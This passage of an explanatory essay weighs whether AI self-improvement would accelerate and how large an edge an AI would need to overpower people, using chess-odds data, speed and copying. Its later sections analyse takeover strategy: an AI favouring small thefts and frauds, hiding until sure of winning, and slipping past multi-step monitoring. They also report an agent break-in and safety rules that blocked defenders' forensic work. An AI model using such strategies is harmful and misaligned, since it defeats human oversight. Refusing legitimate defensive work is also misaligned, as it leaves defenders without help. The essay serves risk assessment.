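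The first step is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

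The calculation is therefore too rough to show which side of the line the loop is on. Two of its authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, and couldn't rule out a long, rapid one.

### Is the acceleration at Anthropic a sign of it?

METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before seems to contradict Naam, who had seen no sign of acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, relays the objections that Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version and that its spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR had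 ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that alone doesn't rule out a contribution from the compute used for experiments.

Even if METR is right, a faster pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If human researchers make an improvement worth 100 units, and each round leads to another 56 per cent as large, the rounds are worth 100, 56, 31, 18 and so on, and add up to about 230. AI has then more than doubled the gain from human work, but the process dies out without new human work. The paper also warns that a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress speed up.

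The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the loop to become much stronger soon. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, a machine can check many of the answers and practise thousands of times. He calculates that an AI that does research ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week.

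The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. A program can immediately measure whether new code trains a model faster, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction is worth two years of effort. AI agents judged such questions poorly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Cunningham's team expects this difference to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one almost free roughly doubles overall efficiency, but the spurt then ends, and another can't begin until AI learns to improve the other process.

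Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects many smaller losses of this kind. In *Lossy self-improvement* he predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that adding agents and compute will bring more and more repetition and waste. He thinks that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

### Do more researchers need more chips?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers what would happen if AI replaced every human in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. It estimates that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, progress would accelerate if *r* is above 1, where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort (λ/β in the earlier formula). Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with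 a median of 1.2, and gives a roughly 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after the first jump, at least for a while.

A median of 1.2 is very close to the threshold, as is the return of 1 in the calculation by Cunningham's team. Historical estimates fall on both sides of it. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

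Much of the remaining disagreement is about experiments. Testing an idea for a better algorithm requires training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If chips are scarce, a million new AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

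How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. Research then goes only twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, but about 330 times as fast if it is 2.58.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used records from leading AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The baseline version counts all research compute alike and gave an elasticity of 2.58. The other version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which have become far more expensive. It gave an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would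 add almost nothing.

There are good reasons for taking either version seriously. Researchers do learn a great deal from small, cheap experiments, and a more efficient algorithm lets them run more experiments on the same chips. But some improvements work well only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had advanced faster at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham's team illustrates the danger with an extreme formula,

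capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in *A* adds nothing until someone builds more chips. This would be saturation in the strict sense, though the ceiling rises whenever *T* does.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue for settling the question with new experiments. An AI company could randomly assign extra staff to some research teams and extra chips to others, then compare what they discover. This would be expensive, so Cunningham's team suggests a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of the extra staff, or a survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

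The number of chips also won't stay fixed. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and those improve AI further. This second loop is slower because it depends on factories and power stations, but it could ease the shortage that limits the first. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress also allowed spending and the number of chips to grow. According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80 per cent chance of taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

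### A loop that fades can still go a long way

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce very large gains before it fades. Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year until AI takes over the research and makes progress eight times as fast (Forethought's median). If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, the growth rate then drops by 19 per cent with every doubling. The first doubling takes six weeks, and progress returns to its old speed only after ten doublings. By then, less than four years after the takeover, software is a thousand times as efficient, a gain that would have taken ten years at the old pace.

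Forethought's overall forecast is broadly similar. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise a model's ability by about 45 ECI points, at 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points roughly double METR's time horizon, so 45 points would multiply it by about 500. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 per cent of the time, and 500 times three hours is about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. Naam finds a time horizon of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, which the same multiplication would raise to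 a little over three weeks of full-time work. Both figures extend a trend far beyond any model measured so far, and progress may be much slower on work that a computer can't check.

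## How large an advantage would an AI need to be dangerous?

A ceiling on machine intelligence would protect people from a takeover only if it were lower than the ability an AI would need to overpower governments, armies and companies. If that ability were 130 on some scale, a ceiling of 120 would protect them, but a ceiling of 140 would leave them in nearly as much danger as a ceiling of 10,000.

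The outcome of a conflict depends on how much better one side is than the other. In chess, only the gap between the two players' ratings matters, whether perfect play would rate 4,000 or 40,000. Gwern notes that I. J. Good's argument requires only that machine intelligence end up above humanity's, not that it grow forever. Gwern assumes it will surpass humanity's, and the dispute with Chollet is about by how much.

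An AI doesn't have to be better at everything to be dangerous, either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that the chess program Stockfish still understands some positions worse than people do. People lose to it anyway, and its rating of about 3700 is more than 800 points above the human record.

A ceiling would help people by letting whoever is behind catch up. Suppose a rogue AI is two years ahead of the AIs that governments control. Without a ceiling, it could stay ahead indefinitely, but with one, the governments' AIs would reach the ceiling two years after it does. This protects people only if the rogue AI can't win during those two years and governments can trust their own AIs.

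Connor Leahy relied on the same point when he replied to Joscha Bach that humanity would probably be in danger before AI reached any limits. According to MLST, even modestly superhuman AI worried Leahy. He agreed with much of Bach's view that intelligence belongs to civilisations, saying that a lot of it is in social networks, tools and culture. But he didn't find this reassuring, because he expected that several superintelligent AIs could coordinate against humanity.

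In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), Leahy asks who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, and he expects that species to win. This defeats the argument that a ceiling alone makes people safe, but it doesn't show that a modest advantage is enough to win. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. How much intelligence helps depends on what else each side has and on how they compete.

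### How small advantages add up

A small advantage can decide a conflict if the two sides compete many times. Suppose one side wins each round with probability *p*, and whoever wins more of *n* rounds wins the contest. If *n* is odd, that side's chance of winning the contest is

sum from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* rounds it wins.

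| Rounds | Wins 51% of rounds | Wins 55% | Wins 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

For small advantages, halving the advantage has about the same effect as cutting the number of rounds to a quarter. A side that wins 52.5 per cent of rounds therefore needs about 400 rounds to have the same 84 per cent chance that a side winning 55 per cent has after 101.

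The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that the loser of one can always play the next. Both assumptions often fail in real conflicts. If an AI's plans all depend on one belief about how people will react, and that belief has a 55 per cent chance of being right, its chance of success is still 55 per cent after a hundred rounds, because it wins or loses them all together. Opponents also learn from their defeats, and a single lost battle can end a war.

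The stakes matter as much as the number of rounds. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources and people have 630. The AI wins 55 per cent of rounds, and the loser of each round gives the winner one unit. The AI's chance of ending up with everything is very close to

1 − (0.45/0.55)^10

or about 87 per cent, even though it starts with less than 2 per cent of the resources. Now suppose that people can make it risk all it has in every round, and match its stake. It then has to double its resources six times in a row, which it manages only about 3 per cent of the time. An AI with a small advantage should therefore prefer many minor contests that it can afford to lose, such as small thefts or frauds, while people should try to force a decisive confrontation early.

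### Chess without a queen

Chess can be used to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of the pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, this way. Titotal won nine games out of ten with an extra queen, about half with two extra bishops, and only about one in fifty with an extra rook. Titotal concludes that a large enough shortage of resources makes a task too hard for any intelligence.

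Stockfish is a poor test of how far skill can make up for missing pieces, because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts a queen down, it rates every move as losing, so it has little basis for preferring the moves most likely to confuse a person. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions built for playing at odds. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these trained against programs that imitate human play, including its mistakes. The grandmaster Sadler explains that at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away a couple more pawns. One player in the discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* beat Stockfish at the first attempt with an extra rook, but lost badly to Leela in positions that should have been easy wins.

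Hikaru Nakamura's results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers. Nakamura is one of the world's best players. The other results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and about one minute in bullet.

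| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Speed | Leela's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | At least 90 minutes each | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
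| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead with a queen for a knight, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the same speed. Even he had a losing record on his first day. Players who get an extra rook have to be very accurate to win. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 per cent.

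More time helps human chess players a great deal. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds, people play about 600 rating points better in a game of several hours than in blitz. In slow games, he expects Leela without a rook to be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight with one rated about 2600. With an extra knight, the American grandmaster Awonder Liang drew four blitz games and lost six, but won one and drew three of his other games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played eight slow games with an extra knight. He led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match, according to the score quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

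Skill can't make up for a large enough disadvantage. Someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat the chess engine Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The beginner attributed the win to Leela having too few pieces left to create complications. Near the end it had only a few possible moves each turn, so a careful person could check them all. An AI with very few ways to act would be in a similar position, however well it understood the situation.

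But chess programs can now overcome larger handicaps than they once could. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting with an extra knight, won five games out of six against the program Komodo. Five years later leading grandmasters were losing to the program Leela even when they started with an extra rook, though mostly in faster games. Kaufman expects programs to keep improving much faster at games with a handicap than at ordinary chess. So programs may still have a lot to gain against people even when they have little left to gain against a perfect opponent.

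### How chess could mislead

Leela is probably somewhat weaker than the figures suggest. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a smaller advantage once they win regularly, and that Leela's quick replies tempt them to play too fast.

The rules of chess also remove several advantages that a more intelligent side could otherwise use. Both players see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces can't change sides. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with several hundred soldiers, and two years later he took the Aztec capital with an army made up mostly of local people who resented Aztec rule. His victory shows that one side can recruit the other's resources, which makes a simple count of them misleading. It doesn't show what intelligence alone can do, because he also had steel, horses and a smallpox epidemic on his side.

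Titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, but argues that the imbalance of resources could also be far greater than in chess. An AI that people discovered early would depend on them for electricity and servers while the world's armies worked together against it, and it would struggle to defend itself against a missile by intelligence alone. Readers replied that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning. People might therefore not know that a conflict had started, whereas chess players know they are in a game.

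People could also get help, which the rules of chess forbid. A beginner with an extra queen would easily beat Leela by copying Stockfish's moves. This supports titotal's suggestion that people might defeat a rogue AI with the help of another AI that is less intelligent but easier to control.

### Speed, copies and shared memory

An AI no smarter than a person could gain a large advantage by thinking faster. If it thinks 50 times as fast, it can do a week's thinking in under three and a half hours. While a government spends three days agreeing on a response, the AI has the equivalent of 150 days to prepare for it. Speed is most useful where actions are also fast, as on computer networks, and much less useful where the AI has to wait for factories.

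Copying also makes it easier for an AI to recover from losses. An army that loses an experienced general loses that experience too, but an AI can save its memory and restart from the saved version. Genewein and colleagues add that AIs can move to other computers, pause indefinitely, and train one copy as a specialist, then duplicate it as often as they need. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. The largest models can't hide on just any computer, though, because they need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that companies and governments control.

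Copies of an AI with the same aims have less reason to cheat one another than people do, and they can share knowledge much faster than people can talk. According to SmarterX, a large group of AI agents broke into a real company's systems in July 2026 and reached milestones that investigators thought a single agent of the same ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. On many tasks, however, adding agents brings quickly diminishing returns.

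Being identical has disadvantages too. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, so their successes and failures aren't independent. And if people capture a copy, they can run it thousands of times in different situations to find out how the rest are likely to behave.

### Would this be enough to take over?

Grace doubts that one very intelligent AI could do much by itself. Like Henrich, she thinks people owe most of their power to shared knowledge, so someone twice as smart as everyone else can only buy a larger share of the same technology, not get technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, for example, still took years with von Neumann's help.

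Grace suggests that the danger depends on the total amount of thinking that AIs do for their own ends. They probably can't take over the world if that total only slightly exceeds von Neumann's, but they probably can if it equals that of a million modern civilisations. The range in between is enormous, and copying is the obvious way for AIs to move up it. A million copies, each as able as a good researcher and thinking 50 times as fast, would do as much thinking as 50 million researchers, while the world has roughly nine million. Grace guesses that AIs will also be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating.

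But most of those copies would work for somebody else. AIs don't vote or own property, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Grace thinks that this puts them at a severe disadvantage in gaining power, and that people will be wary of employing a system whose aims they don't understand. She also compares AIs with corporations, which pursue goals and do things no individual could, yet remain more or less under control. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a corporation can't copy its staff, and they can refuse orders or talk to journalists.

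Narayanan and Kapoor also want to separate capability from power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes many ways to do so, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. These measures could deny even a very capable AI the means to act, but they work only where companies apply them properly. The agents in the July break-in, for example, were supposed to be isolated from one another. A company that is losing to its competitors may also be tempted to give its AI more access and check it less.

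An AI could also get resources without a legal right to them, by stealing money or hiring people who don't know who is paying. It wouldn't need extraordinary powers of persuasion, for which there is limited evidence so far. The defenders' best reply is that theft and fraud leave traces, and that an AI with little to start with couldn't recover from many mistakes.

People will have AI tools too. Grace argues that an AI should be compared with people using the best tools available, and that the gap may then be small. She expects AIs acting alone to have a clear advantage in fast-moving situations, but a smaller one in large, important tasks, where using a tool adds little time. One reader of her article replied that if AIs are better than people, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI, because the person only slows things down. The person may slow the work, but is also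 there to make sure the AI does what people want.

AI helped Hugging Face detect the July break-in and later reconstruct it. But when the company's staff first asked leading models to analyse the attack, the models' safety rules blocked the work, and the staff had to use a different model, GLM (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)). Defenders need AIs that are able and willing to help, and that aren't secretly helping the attacker.

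Grace's case is strongest if AIs gain power slowly, because people then have time to learn from early failures. The first responses to the July attack were quick. Members of Congress asked questions and proposed a "kill switch" for AI, according to Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds a pledge by the industry and a bill to ban superintelligence. But questions, pledges and bills don't stop an AI by themselves. An AI that understands its situation might also avoid failing early by behaving well until it has enough power.

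Staying hidden is difficult if a takeover requires many steps. Suppose it requires 20, and people have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. An AI would complete all 20 unnoticed about 12 per cent of the time. If better monitoring raised the chance of noticing each step to 30 per cent, it would go unnoticed less than once in a thousand attempts. But there may be a great many AIs, and if they made a thousand independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one went unnoticed would be about 55 per cent. That figure assumes that people change nothing after catching earlier attempts.
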